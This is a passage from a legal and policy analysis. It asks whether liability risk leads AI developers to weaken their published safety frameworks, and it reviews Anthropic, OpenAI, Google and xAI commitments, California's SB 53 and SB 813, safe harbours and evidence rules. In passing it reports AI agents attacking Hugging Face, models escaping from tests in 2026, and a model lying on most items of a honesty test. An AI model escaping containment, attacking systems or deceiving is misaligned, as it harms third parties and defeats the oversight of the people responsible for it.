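| 62.5% | 45% | Weak | Equal |
| 80% | 52% | Weak | Weak |

A high threshold also has a drawback, because a developer with a 60% chance of breaking the strong promise would still do slightly better by making it. If the developer already knew it would not keep the promise, it could also face a fraud claim.

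The chance that a real developer will miss its promises is hard to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and notes that outsiders have done little to assess whether developers comply with their frameworks. A cautious lawyer could easily put the chance of missing a demanding promise above 25%.

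The model doesn't account for the size of the award. If juries award twice as much on average when a developer has missed a strong promise, perhaps by adding punitive damages, the 60% counts as 120%, and the thresholds fall from 25% to 10% and from 62.5% to 25%. The model also assumes a lawsuit has already been filed, so it leaves out the possibility that a broken public promise attracts more lawsuits, or that better testing prevents some.

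The biggest omission from this analysis is probably that a developer can do outside testing without promising it. Suppose a developer with a weak promise has a 30% chance of being liable if it skips the testing and a 22% chance if it does the testing, and that a strong promise changes those chances to 60% and 20%. The strong promise then reduces the overall risk of liability only if the developer has less than a 6.25% chance of missing it. A careful developer may therefore face the least legal risk if it does extensive safety work but promises little of it.

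A weaker promise can lead a developer to skip testing it would otherwise have done. Suppose the developer expects a 2% chance of a $500 million lawsuit, and the testing costs $3 million, including the delay. For simplicity, assume that the testing doesn't affect the chance of a lawsuit. After a strong promise, skipping the testing raises the chance of being held liable if sued by 40 percentage points, at an expected cost of $4 million (40% × 2% × $500 million), so the developer does the testing. After a weak promise, skipping it raises that chance by only 8 points, at an expected cost of $0.8 million, so the developer skips it.

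The developer can compare its costs before it publishes anything. If it makes the strong promise and keeps it, testing and expected liability together cost $5 million. Making a weak promise and not testing costs $3 million, or $4.5 million if courts compare the developer with its rivals. This developer would therefore prefer the weak promise even if its rivals' promises count against it.

### What pushes developers to promise more?

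As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a developer that takes substantial precautions is less likely to injure anyone and less likely to lose in court if it does. Developers seem to recognise this. In the cases Ramakrishnan found about injuries from a model's dangerous behaviour, no developer argued that the behaviour had been impossible to predict or prevent. They argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions, a defence that works only if they can show what those precautions were.

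Kierans and colleagues argue that comprehensive safety documentation serves developers' commercial interests as well as safety, partly by reducing the liability of responsible companies. That is plausible if a developer's records show that it found a problem and fixed it, but less so if they show that it released the model anyway. A diligence defence also rewards running tests and keeping records, which a developer can do without promising anything in advance.

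Under the model, comparison with rivals could give developers a strong reason to promise more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, but a company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. If a defendant's promise is vague, the plaintiff may well find a precise version of it in another company's framework.

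The precise version would help show that the precaution was feasible. But the median score is a better guide to what companies usually promise, and it is low. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belonged to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious documents because they face less pressure to carry them out. A leading developer would surely make the same argument to a jury. Comparison with rivals may therefore add much less than the model's 15 percentage points to the risk of a weak promise.

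A bank choosing an AI model may want a definite commitment to outside testing, so a vague framework could lose the developer the sale. But concern for its reputation may lead the developer to promise less, because a trial over a broken promise would bring bad publicity. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of empirical research, which found that reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose in court.

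Most readers won't study the difference between "will" and "may" in a long document. Published scores can help them. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, for example, give lower scores for discretionary wording. They cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when reputation affects their hiring or relations with regulators.

Under SB 53, a developer cannot escape liability by publishing nothing. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model for Other States* (Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the required topics include the use of third parties to assess risks. The developer in the hospital case therefore could not leave outside testing out of its framework, but it could write that it uses outside specialists "where appropriate".

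*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, accepts that SB 53 holds developers to their own commitments but argues that transparency alone is not enough. Doing so may even add to the problem, because a developer that breaks a precise promise risks a civil penalty as well as a private lawsuit, and the law leaves it free to make a vaguer one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a firmer minimum, because companies that sign it must give regulators frameworks that meet specified criteria.

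### What if every developer promises less?

In the model, rivals' promises protect the public only if enough rivals make them. Suppose five developers have a 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% chance of failing to keep the strong promise, and courts treat the promise as a benchmark if at least three developers make it.

If all five developers make the strong promise, none has a reason to drop it alone. Even the developer most likely to fail to meet it is liable 40% of the time with the strong promise and would be liable 45% of the time with the weak one. But if the three developers most likely to fail all switch to the weak promise at once, plaintiffs can no longer use the strong promise as an industry benchmark, even though the other two still make it. A weak promise then leads to liability only 30% of the time. Those three were liable 32%, 36% and 40% of the time with the strong promise, so all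 of them are better off, and none would gain by switching back alone.

The three developers could all start promising less without conspiring. One large verdict over a missed promise could frighten all of them, or their lawyers could independently give them the same cautious advice. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a similar danger in developers' conduct, where one company's irresponsible practices can weaken the others' incentives to be careful when competition is intense.

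The standard of care would still apply if every developer promised less, because courts can find a whole industry's precautions inadequate. If all five developers kept doing two weeks of outside testing without publishing a commitment to it, a plaintiff could still try to prove that custom through witnesses and records. Old frameworks would also remain evidence that developers once considered the testing practical. But the plaintiff would need more expert testimony and discovery, which some people with good claims could not afford.

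### How can wording reduce exposure without changing conduct?

The developer in the hospital case could rewrite its promise in several ways without changing anything about how it tests its models.

| Technique | Rewritten promise | Effect on the patient's case |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | "We may use outside specialists where appropriate." | Skipping the testing no longer clearly breaks the promise |
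| Condition tied to rivals | "We will use outside specialists unless competitors release similar models without doing so." | A rival's conduct can cancel the promise |
| Unfinished plans | "We are developing a programme of outside testing." | The developer hasn't said when the testing will start |
| Easy amendment | "We may change this policy at any time." | The developer can drop the promise before a release |

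Real frameworks contain similar wording. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant decisions, including whether to pause development. In the frameworks they assessed, OpenAI left all final decisions to its leadership, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Google DeepMind described tailoring its safeguards as risks arose, instead of specifying them all in advance.

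Some companies also measured risk against what others were doing. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so Meta's model could stay below it if a rival had an equally capable one. Anthropic reserved the option to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones and its own contribution to the risk would be small, though it also committed to acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to act. Because conditions like these depend on what competitors do, one developer's weaker safeguards could lead others to weaken theirs without anyone rewriting a framework.

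Developers have good reasons for some of this flexibility. Nobody yet knows which safeguards will work best on future models, and a company that promises a particular test may find a better one six months later. Stelling and colleagues say that flexibility can be useful when a framework is used to develop better practices, but is a serious drawback when it is used to hold a company to account. They also report an argument by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards.

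Vague wording gives a developer only limited legal protection. If the developer promised outside testing "where appropriate", the patient's lawyer can ask who decided it was inappropriate for this model, and why. If someone at the developer had written in an email that the launch could not wait, that would damage the developer's case even though the developer had broken no precise promise.

It is particularly hard to tell from a framework's wording alone why a developer has made it easy to amend. The National Law Review has published advice that companies treat their framework as a "living governance document", which makes sense when the technology changes every few months. The same flexibility allows a developer to drop a promise it is about to break, though California's publication rule lets a plaintiff's lawyer compare the two versions of the framework and check the date of the change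 against the launch schedule.

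## Have published commitments become weaker, and is liability the cause?

Some commitments have become weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have also added new reports, reviews and outside checks. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to the weakening, and studies of company forecasts suggest that the threat of lawsuits can make firms say less. But developers blame competition, and Anthropic's changes fit that explanation better. The causes are hard to separate because the legal risks, the competition and the technology all changed at about the same time.

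### What did Anthropic give up?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required fixed sets of safeguards for models with certain abilities. For instance, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to meet its "ASL-3" standards for deployment and security. If it couldn't do that immediately, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who ran the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed too, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until it met the security standard.

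Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this system, and the company has since revised the new policy four times. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

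| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic will pause training, and withdraw the model or delete its weights if temporary measures fail | Anthropic will delay in two situations that depend on competitors, and "would strongly consider" pausing in others |
| Safeguards for future models | Required standards, though Anthropic had not yet written the highest ones | Recommendations for the industry, plus company goals that are "not hard commitments" |
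| Public reporting | Summaries of test results and safeguards with each deployment | A detailed Risk Report every three to six months |
| Who decides whether safeguards are good enough | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, plus the board and an outside trust if the decision depends heavily on rivals' risks |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, after consulting the trust |

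Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay cover only models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that are part of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise would apply if one rival were a month behind and careless about safeguards, because Anthropic would not be clearly in the lead and its competitors would not all have strong safeguards.

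That gap is serious because a company is most tempted to cut corners when it is in a close race with a careless rival. The wording would also make a plaintiff's case harder, because the plaintiff would have to prove what Anthropic knew about other companies' unreleased models. Under version 2.2, the plaintiff could have started with Anthropic's own test results.

But the patient in the hospital case would lose little from the change. Version 2.2 listed cyberattacks as a danger that needed more investigation but tied no required safeguards to them, and version 3.4 has no threshold for cyberattacks. The patient would do better to rely on the document Anthropic publishes to comply with SB 53, since that law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks.

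The old promise was also less firm than it sounded. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave a personal explanation of the new one in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published the day the new policy was released. He expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had also said explicitly that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A jury would have heard about that reservation along with the promise.

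Anthropic had been loosening parts of the policy since 2024. In October of that year it stopped specifying its tests in advance, because predefined tests could miss new risks, and doubled one of the intervals between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level of danger before its models reached that level. On May 14, 2025, it excluded more kinds of malicious insider from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic said that stolen weights were not the main danger from models at that level. That may be right, but a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly point out how soon the release followed the change.

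### How do the other developers' promises compare?

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version instead required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

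Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has included a broader condition since February 2025. The company describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that whether it adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether others do.

| Framework | Promise | How firm it is | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Sufficient safeguards before deploying a model with "high" capability | A requirement, with an exception for competitors' conduct | OpenAI's leadership |
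| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable | Firm wording, but "unacceptable" is a judgment | OpenAI, advised by its own safety group |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | New evaluations after a "material increase in performance" | Depends on what counts as material | Google, in practice |
| xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | No deployment if a model lies more than half the time on a particular test | A fixed number | xAI, in practice |

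The last two rows come from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which describes disputes over both promises. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, so this is a critic's account.

In February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The timing suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google could still argue that its further tests satisfied the promise.

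xAI's promise left much less room for argument. The company undertook not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49%.

These disputes are mostly about whether companies kept their promises, not whether they weakened them. But xAI published a precise limit a week before releasing a model that exceeded it, which is some evidence that it was not worried about lawyers quoting its framework to establish liability. If it had been, it could have left out the number or written the exception for coding models into the framework.

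### Where do developers now promise more?

Anthropic's new policy added some duties. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It now publishes Risk Reports, which must explain whether and why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that the company's models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways it doesn't know about. It also lists reasons the company could be wrong, including the possibility that the models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

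Some later revisions strengthened outside oversight. The April 2026 revision lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside trust in the table above, demand an external review of a Risk Report and requires it to approve the reviewers. The July revision requires Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from the public version. But it also requires fewer staff to see the complete report, at least 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance.

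Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do this. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027, and finished in October 2026. Missing a goal stated with "moderate confidence" would hardly support a fraud claim, but the goal had a date and a measurable result, so anyone could see whether Anthropic had missed it.

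Anthropic has since gone beyond its written policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic made this commitment unilaterally. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Version 3.4 did not clearly require that pause. Nine months after giving up a promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily paused releases, though not training.

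OpenAI described several new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company also says it trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

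That last statement is as precise as anything in a framework, and OpenAI published it in the same month that California sued the company over its earlier assurances about monitoring and containment. If the new statement proved false, the state could easily use it against OpenAI. So the threat of liability did not stop OpenAI from being specific, although the company also badly needed to reassure people after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

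### What reasons do developers give?

Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy is that one company's restraint may achieve little. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It admits that this had not yet happened when it changed the policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

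Karnofsky's second reason, quoted by Gallagher, was that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding them could force a commercially disastrous slowdown. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. The problem resembles Wagner's argument that liability discourages companies from investigating their own products, except that here the consequences of finding a danger would have come from the company's own promise rather than from a court.

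GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. But it worries that other developers will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding comparable reports or goals.

Anthropic does not mention lawsuits among the reasons it gives in its policy. It mentions the law mainly to explain that it will address SB 53 and similar requirements in separate documents, and that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, not a statutory one. That could reduce its exposure under the statute, but Anthropic says the purpose is to keep the policy focused on the worst risks.

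The clearest public argument that candour creates legal risk comes from a commentator and concerns a different kind of document from a safety framework. Before Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, The State of AI argued that a frank description of AI's dangers would give every plaintiff's lawyer a document in which the company conceded that its main product might be catastrophically dangerous.

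Anthropic did include such a warning in its S-1, which refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The filing's section on risks is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. A company selling shares has a legal reason to warn investors, because they can't easily complain later that it hid a risk it had described. But a long list of warnings isn't necessarily frank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot".

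The lack of any public statement about lawsuits proves little, because a company that said it was weakening its promises to avoid being sued would give plaintiffs new evidence, and its lawyers' advice is normally confidential. Lawyers such as Och publicly advise companies not to promise more than they can carry out. At least one developer's lawyer has very likely said the same in private.

The content of Anthropic's changes is more informative. A company that mainly feared lawsuits would probably promise less and disclose less, but Anthropic promised less and disclosed more. For example, it has committed to acknowledging when a model poses significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Plaintiffs could use such an acknowledgement to prove foreseeability, or sue for misrepresentation if Anthropic described its current safeguards falsely. Competition explains this combination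 fairly well, because a company can publish reports without falling behind its rivals, as it would if it paused development.

Companies also drop commitments that create hardly any risk of a private lawsuit. In 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical situation. Few people could have sued Google for breaking it. In July 2024, before any California disclosure law was in force, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's once those policies became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

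### Why is it so hard to isolate liability?

Four other pressures were changing while developers revised their frameworks.

**Competition.** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were releasing stronger models every few months, so a delay cost more than it had in 2023.

California's SB 53 took effect less than two months before Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher doubts that the law's penalties deter a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars. But a finding that a company broke the law could cost it more than the penalty.

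**Evidence about risk.** Some early promises proved hard to apply. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research more than once since February 2026, partly because it had not decided how to treat a case in which AI tools sped up research while other factors slowed it. The 2026 incidents in which models escaped from tests gave developers a reason to promise more about containment.

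Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies usually become much more interested in that practice. A company preparing to sell shares also has to satisfy investors, who may want fewer promises that could interrupt product sales.

Anthropic provides the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because in December 2025 it had both a voluntary policy and a separate framework for SB 53. Its rivals and its knowledge of the risks were the same for both documents. Gallagher found the SB 53 framework significantly thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. That suggests that a company promises less when the state can enforce the promise, although a document written to satisfy a statute might be thinner anyway. Anthropic describes much of the framework's content as an evolution of practices it had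 followed for years.

However, the comparison is almost no help in judging whether fear of negligence lawsuits weakens commitments. An injured person can use either document as evidence of what Anthropic considered necessary, so that fear would be a reason to weaken both and can't explain why one was thinner than the other.

A better study would compare many frameworks from before and after SB 53 took effect, including some from developers the law does not cover. Researchers could score each framework by the share of its promises that an outsider could check. Suppose that share fell from 50% to 40% among covered developers and from 35% to 32% among the others. The drop would be 10 points for covered developers and 3 for the others, so the law might be responsible for the 7-point difference.

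Even a careful version of this study would have problems. Only about a dozen companies have published substantial frameworks. Those the law doesn't cover tend to be smaller or less advanced, so the two groups might have changed differently even without the law. Developers also knew what SB 53 would require months before it took effect. And the 7 points would combine the effects of state penalties, compulsory publication and any increase in private lawsuits.

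To isolate the effect of tort liability, researchers would need a change that affected private lawsuits but not the state's powers. A large verdict that depended on a framework would help, as would a California Supreme Court decision barring juries from seeing frameworks. Researchers could then check whether developers rewrote their promises about injuries to individuals, such as those involving children or mental health, more than their promises about biological weapons. Comparing states would not work well, because a developer usually publishes the same framework in every state.

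Discovery might produce more direct evidence. If an early draft of a framework promised two weeks of testing and the final version did not, emails between managers could show whether they worried about lawsuits, cost or a rival's launch.

### What happened in other fields?

Researchers have studied a similar problem with companies' earnings forecasts. Shareholders may sue a company that misses its forecast, much as a plaintiff may use a broken safety promise against a developer.

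*Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined companies involved in 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005 over their disclosures. After the lawsuits, the companies gave investors less information, and the study found no sign that they improved their disclosures. But these companies had often just had bad news, which could also make managers reluctant to make forecasts.

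Companies seem to disclose more when the threat of lawsuits is reduced. In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour for some predictions by public companies. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson studied 523 computer and drug companies in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (2001). After the change, more of the companies published forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The technology industry was also booming at the time, which may explain part of the increase.

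Both studies mainly measured how much companies said. *The Effect of Legal Environment on Voluntary Disclosure* (Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough, 2002) also looked at precision. It compared earnings forecasts in the United States with forecasts in Canada, where shareholders were much less likely to sue. Canadian managers made forecasts more often, more precisely and further ahead. This is probably the closest evidence for the worry that liability makes safety frameworks vaguer, although the two countries differ in other ways.

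A later study, *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019), found evidence of the opposite effect. It used three legal changes that raised or lowered the risk of shareholder lawsuits for some companies but not others. Companies issued fewer forecasts when their risk fell and more when it rose, mainly because of changes in forecasts of bad news. Shareholders can sue a company for keeping bad news quiet, so disclosing it can reduce the company's legal risk. This suggests that liability could encourage AI developers to warn about a model's dangers even while it discourages them from making promises about how they will control those dangers.

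None of these results gives a reliable estimate for safety frameworks. A manager can't guarantee next year's earnings, but a developer can usually keep a promise to run a test if it is willing to delay a release, so a precise safety promise should be less frightening to make than a precise forecast. Earnings forecasts are also optional, whereas the largest developers must now publish frameworks. And shareholders had already won large settlements over misleading statements, while no jury has yet set damages for breaking a safety framework.

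Privacy policies are a closer match in one respect, because the law requires companies to publish them. In *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2020), Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues compared 6,278 policies from before and after the EU's main data protection law took effect in 2018. The policies became considerably longer and covered more of what companies did with people's data. They also became more specific on average, although some covered more topics in vaguer terms, so the threat of heavy fines did not make policies vaguer overall. But the EU law lists what a privacy notice must contain and requires clear language, while SB 53 lets a developer decide how precise its promises should be.

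## Which legal rules could keep commitments both ambitious and usable in court?

A legal minimum is probably the best way to stop developers from promising less, as long as injured people can still sue for negligence. Safe harbours and rules that stop juries from hearing about promises could encourage developers to promise more, but mostly by making a broken promise less useful to the person it harmed. Extra damages would help plaintiffs without weakening promises, though they work worst where a developer gains most from not investigating. California considered a safe harbour for AI developers and in September 2026 passed a law without one.

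### Safe harbours in exchange for outside oversight

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) contains the best-developed proposal. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its standards and accept a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over harm that someone else caused by misusing its models.

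A developer would lose the protection by behaving recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body could withdraw it if the developer broke the standards. The protection would not cover a model that escaped during internal use, or claims under statutes such as consumer protection laws.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI developers need similar protection because AI has even more uses and almost any misuse of it is foreseeable. Without that protection, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first safety standards. Ball adds that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims.

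The hospital patient would lose an ordinary negligence claim under this plan, because a criminal misused the model. To win, the patient would have to prove that the developer was reckless or grossly negligent in skipping the outside testing, or that it lied about it. A broken promise would be good evidence of recklessness, especially alongside an email ordering staff to skip the test. But if the developer had promised only "appropriate" testing and then done less than its rivals, the patient would probably get nothing.

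Ambitious promises would become safer to make. A certified developer that promised two weeks of testing and did only ten days would have little to fear from a misuse claim. But it would also have little legal reason to promise or do more than its certification required.

Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that conditional liability shields could "ossify" safety practices while the understanding of AI safety is still at an early stage. Suppose a shield protects certified developers, certification requires only in-house tests, and two weeks of outside testing would cost $3 million and prevent $4 million of expected harm. Under negligence law, a developer has a reason to do the outside testing, because a jury could find it careless not to. The shield would let the developer save the $3 million and leave other people to bear the $4 million of expected harm.

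Ball answers that the private bodies would compete and could update their standards faster than a government agency. If the commission revoked a lax body's licence, every developer certified by that body would lose its protection, so careful developers would avoid lax bodies. This threat may not be very credible, because revocation would also remove protection from developers that had done nothing wrong. Ball accepts that it is a blunt instrument for serious misconduct, and a body could let its standards slowly fall out of date without committing misconduct that serious.

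Ball also suggests weaker versions of the safe harbour. It might apply only to incidents below a limit such as $500 million in property damage, or the law might presume that a certified developer took reasonable care.

### How California's safe harbour disappeared

California's SB 813 originally offered defendants stronger protection than Ball's proposal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes near-total immunity from claims for injury and property damage. A defendant would have had a complete defence if a private body had certified the model or application at the time of the injury, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

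The committee gave the example of a company that buys a certified system for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The committee expected a "check-the-box" approach to safety and thought that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. It also pointed out that Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

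| Version of SB 813 | Effect on a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a complete defence, except to claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the plaintiff rebuts this |
| June 2026 | No protection, but failing to meet one of the new standards does not by itself create liability |
| September 2026 (enacted) | An audit is relevant evidence, but not conclusive |

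The May 2025 presumption would have disadvantaged injured people much less than the original defence. A plaintiff already has to prove that the developer was careless, and admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption would have rebutted it. Proof that the developer had broken its own framework might have been enough to do so.

Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom then planned to bring the bill back with a different type of legal protection. But later versions dropped the presumption, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and the law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 contains no liability shield.

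The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

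This provision is close to the ordinary rule that complying with a statute is evidence of care. A developer can show the jury a good audit, and the plaintiff can argue that the auditor missed something. The provision isn't limited to favourable audits, so a plaintiff could presumably use a critical one. The law therefore disadvantages injured people very little, but it also gives developers only a modest reason to seek an audit and no particular reason to promise more.

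Fathom argued that experts should keep the standard of care up to date, because a jury may have to decide what was reasonable ten years earlier in a field that has since changed completely. It also wanted plaintiffs to still be able to take their cases to court. The enacted law fits both aims better than the bill Fathom first sponsored, if the agency's working groups can identify useful standards.

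Other states may still adopt a liability shield. A bill analysis from the Ohio Legislature describes a rebuttable presumption against liability for injuries and property damage caused by a verified AI system. The Virginia General Assembly asked a commission to report on independent verification organisations by November 1, 2026.

### Keeping ambitious promises away from the jury

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 is meant to keep the fear of lawsuits from discouraging repairs after an accident. A similar rule could cover safety promises that go beyond what the law requires. Under it, a jury could not treat a broken promise as proof of carelessness, but could hear about it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the developer denied that it was.

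The hospital patient would lose the best evidence of breach. The developer could keep the promise out of the trial almost entirely by admitting that two weeks of outside testing was feasible. The patient would then have to rely on rivals' practices and on the costs and benefits of testing. Rule 407 also excludes repairs as evidence of "culpable conduct", so a close copy of it would make punitive damages harder to win. Any such rule would need an exception for misrepresentation claims, or a developer could lie in its framework and then prevent the jury from reading it.

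The bigger problem is that such a rule could produce bolder promises and less testing. In the earlier example, outside testing cost the developer $3 million. After a strong promise, skipping the testing added $4 million to its expected liability, so it did the testing. If the jury could not hear about the promise, skipping the testing might add only $0.8 million, as it did after a weak promise. Even with a certain $1 million penalty from the state, the total would be $1.8 million, still less than the cost of testing, so the developer would do best to make the strong promise and then break it.

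A narrower rule could exclude only promises that demand more than reasonable care, as New York's rule on internal policies already does. But developers couldn't count on this protection unless most states adopted the rule, because they publish one framework for the whole country and people can sue them in many states.

Courts have sometimes doubted that companies avoid safety measures for fear of creating evidence. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's version of the repair rule to a strict products liability claim. The court thought a mass manufacturer was unlikely to risk many more lawsuits by leaving a dangerous product unimproved just to keep one plaintiff from using the improvement as evidence. That reasoning is weaker for promises, because a developer can improve its testing without announcing it.

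### Protecting candid self-assessments

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports about its errors to a specialised safety organisation, and patients who sue generally can't obtain those reports or use them at trial, though they can still get their own medical records. A similar privilege for AI developers would protect an engineer's frank analysis of what went wrong, but not the underlying facts.

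| Evidence in the hospital case | Under a rule like the one on repairs | Under a privilege like the one for hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| The published promise of outside testing | Can't prove carelessness, but may prove feasibility | Available, because it was never confidential |
| A confidential analysis warning that the model could shut down hospitals | Available | Not available if the developer prepared it for the safety organisation |
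| Ordinary test records | Available | Available |
| An executive's email ordering staff to skip the test | Available, perhaps without its references to the promise | Available |

By keeping internal studies confidential, the privilege might encourage a developer that feared plaintiffs would use its findings against it to study a near miss more thoroughly. It would not give the developer any new reason to put a precise commitment in its framework.

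An AI developer's victims would probably lose more from such a privilege than hospital patients do. Someone injured in surgery can show the medical records to an independent surgeon, who will usually understand them. Few people outside the leading developers could work out from raw test logs what the developer's own engineers had concluded, and many of those who could either depend on the developers for access or used to work for them.

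Developers might also route every awkward document through the safety organisation. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by excluding from the privilege anything a company must produce by law. The Florida Supreme Court similarly held in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017) that a hospital could not use the federal privilege to withhold incident records that state law required it to keep. Under the same principle, a developer could not withhold the risk summaries that California's SB 53 requires.

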